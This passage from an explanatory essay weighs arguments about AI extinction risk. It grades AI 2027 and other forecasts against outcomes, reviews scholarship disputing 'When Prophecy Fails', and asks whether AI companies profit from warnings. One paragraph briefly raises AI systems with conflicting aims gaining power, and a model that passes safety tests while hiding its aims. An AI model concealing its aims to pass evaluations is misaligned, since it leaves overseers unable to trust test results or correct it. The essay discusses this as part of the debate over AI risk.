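| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June | October |
| Leading American company's advantage over rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The group deserves credit for publishing its misses. On the coding test, the starting score was 72 per cent, so the models made only about a fifth of the predicted gain. But the overall figure depends on the group's own choices. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the group averaged categories rather than individual predictions. The mean of the individual predictions would have been 75 per cent, and the median 84 per cent. The group's score for time horizons was 1.04 against a central forecast from its model, but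 0.66 against its original graph, which contained an error.

The speed-up that AI gives to AI research is harder to grade. AI Futures Project had overestimated it for early 2025, before a METR trial found that programmers took longer on their tasks when allowed to use AI. The group told readers in replies that it wished it had better estimates. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) still gives most weight to the speed-up in coding, though it acknowledges that time horizons are easier to measure. In a reply to a critic on the blog Second Thoughts, an AI 2027 author said that revenue had since moved further ahead of the forecast, which fits the later and higher figure.

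Other forecasts from the same circles have a mixed but respectable record. In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, forecast the next five years of AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls that forecast remarkably accurate, though the post's author helped write AI 2027. Kokotajlo expected American limits on chip exports in mid-2024 and AI victories at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both came in late 2022. He also expected a wave of AI propaganda that did not come. *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard* (2026) grades an essay that predicted human-level AI by 2027. Of the essay's eight main predictions, three were on track and one, that open models would fade, was clearly wrong. The other four were open or too early to grade.

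All this tests whether the forecasters understand how fast AI is improving, not whether AI systems will have aims that conflict with ours, gain power or kill anyone. A reader of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* on LessWrong complained that nobody can grade a claim that a model has the right aims until something goes wrong. Researchers can look for bad behaviour in tests, so the complaint is slightly too pessimistic, but a model that passes may still be hiding its aims.

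AI progress that arrives on schedule also does not favour the worried over the sceptics. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to keep improving too, so another year of higher scores would not surprise them. By Bayes' rule, evidence that both sides expected should hardly change anyone's mind about extinction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* notes that Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, and the founders of the AI company Mechanize disagree partly about how much benchmarks reveal of progress towards human-level AI. They could therefore predict the same test scores and still disagree about when human-level AI will arrive.

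Landau-Taylor's complaint about qualifications applies here too. The title named 2027, but the authors later added a prominent note that this was their single most likely year for human-level AI and that their median estimates ran from 2028 to 2032. They had already said so in a footnote, so the note was not an excuse made after the date had passed. A range is also a real prediction, though readers have to wait longer to check it. Yudkowsky avoids giving dates, which makes his forecast harder to check.

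### What happens when a prophecy fails

People who expect AI forecasters to cling to their beliefs after a predicted date has passed can cite *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, said that beings from space had warned her of a great flood on 21 December and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. The psychologists joined the group without revealing that they were researchers. *When Prophecy Fails* reported that when neither flood nor saucers came, the members believed more firmly than before and began to look for converts. The case helped launch the theory of cognitive dissonance, which concerns the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs and how people reduce it.

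In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, Kelly (2025) used newly opened archives to argue that most of this is untrue. The group had been seeking converts for months before December. One follower had announced the prophecy to the press and in a magazine, and Martin said beings from space had told her to spread the news. After the flood failed to come, she recanted and the group broke up.

The psychologists had also influenced what they were studying. The group revered Riecken as "Brother Henry", and he encouraged this. On the night of the failure he mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out. When he came back and said his doubts were gone, Martin cheered up and wrote the famous message that the group's goodness had persuaded God to call off the flood. According to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the psychologists and their paid observers made up a third of the membership.

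Later researchers mostly did not find that a failed prophecy leads a group to recruit more. In *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, Kelly (2025) cites studies of a Pentecostal group, a Baha'i group and the Jehovah's Witnesses in which a failed date did not increase recruitment and usually reduced it. He argues that scholars have overestimated how often such groups survive, because surviving groups are easier to find and study than dissolved ones. He concludes that most groups die after a failure, though those that rely on a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, do better than those that rely on a leader's revelations.

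Other scholars disagree. Influential reviews by J. Gordon Melton and Lorne Dawson concluded that groups often survive failed prophecies, though Kelly disputes the cases they used. The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief that Martin and her closest followers became more committed to UFOs in general, and that the study's flaws weaken the theory of cognitive dissonance less than Kelly supposes. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as persistence, because Kelly counts only continued belief in the specific prophecy.

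Given this research, nobody can assume that believers will hold on more tightly when a predicted date passes. If AI forecasters do keep their view, a critic has to examine their reasons. AI Futures Project lengthened its timelines during 2025 as results came in, which is how people should respond to evidence. It would be more suspicious if no result could lower its estimate of the danger.

A LessWrong post about the article, also called *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, notes that Yudkowsky had relied on the old study in an essay about how groups become more extreme. It also retells the affair as one in which the psychologists made a bold prediction that failed. If Kelly is right, they held on to their prediction much longer than Martin did to hers.

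### Does the industry gain from the fear?

Another argument about the origins of the extinction story concerns money instead of religion. Philip Ball argues that the AI industry imposed the story on everyone else. In his account, technology companies have encouraged a myth of brilliant men whose inventions ordinary people can't understand, and a product that might kill everyone makes its inventors look brilliant. Ball also objects that journalists assume the people who build AI must know best. This is a fair point, since an expert on training language models may know little about pandemics, armies or power grids.

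The linguist Emily Bender has made a similar case for years. Columbia Journalism Review quotes her complaint that "AI bros scream 'Look a monster!'" to distract from data theft, energy use and bias. In May 2026 she told the BBC that the companies' warnings were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). Wallens (2026), in *The End of the World As We (Don’t) Know It*, asks why companies that think extinction is near do not shut down their systems.

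This argument works like the one about religion. If companies would issue warnings whether or not the danger was real, their warnings are weak evidence of it. Besides attracting investors, warnings may make a company sound responsible enough to influence how governments regulate it. But having these motives does not show that companies issue warnings because of them. A better test would be whether their sales or valuations rise after a warning, and whether they still issue warnings when doing so costs them money.

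The history counts against Ball's claim about where the story came from. He himself mentions Stephen Hawking's warnings and Bostrom's 2014 book, which appeared before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Landau-Taylor reports that Yudkowsky's predictions of superintelligence inspired Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei to start AI companies. If so, the fear helped create the industry. Ball is more persuasive about how the story spread, since rich companies can get attention that a philosopher or an online forum could not.

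Some of the people giving warnings, including Coxon and Hinton, gave up their jobs. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely about the dangers. Others have nothing obvious to gain. On Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, Bender's podcast, Nathalie Maréchal lamented that Senator Bernie Sanders, whom she admires for his long support of workers, had accepted the case that AI could cause extinction "hook, line, and sinker". Sanders is very unlikely to want to raise the companies' share price, though critics can treat him as proof of how well the companies have sold the story.

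Ball also drops the charge of cynical marketing by writing that the companies now seem to believe the myth themselves. Sincere belief would also partly answer Wallens's question. A company's leaders might think AI is dangerous and keep building it because they expect rivals to continue if they stop, or because they want the money and are willing to take the risk. Her question is a good one to ask about their conduct, but their answer would not show how dangerous AI is.

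People can also play down the danger out of self-interest. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and the investor Marc Andreessen could lose money if fear of AI led to strict regulation. A reader who discounts Anthropic's warnings because of its interests should discount Huang's and Andreessen's reassurances too. Hinton's resignation is good evidence that he means what he says, although a sincere expert can be wrong about systems that nobody has built.
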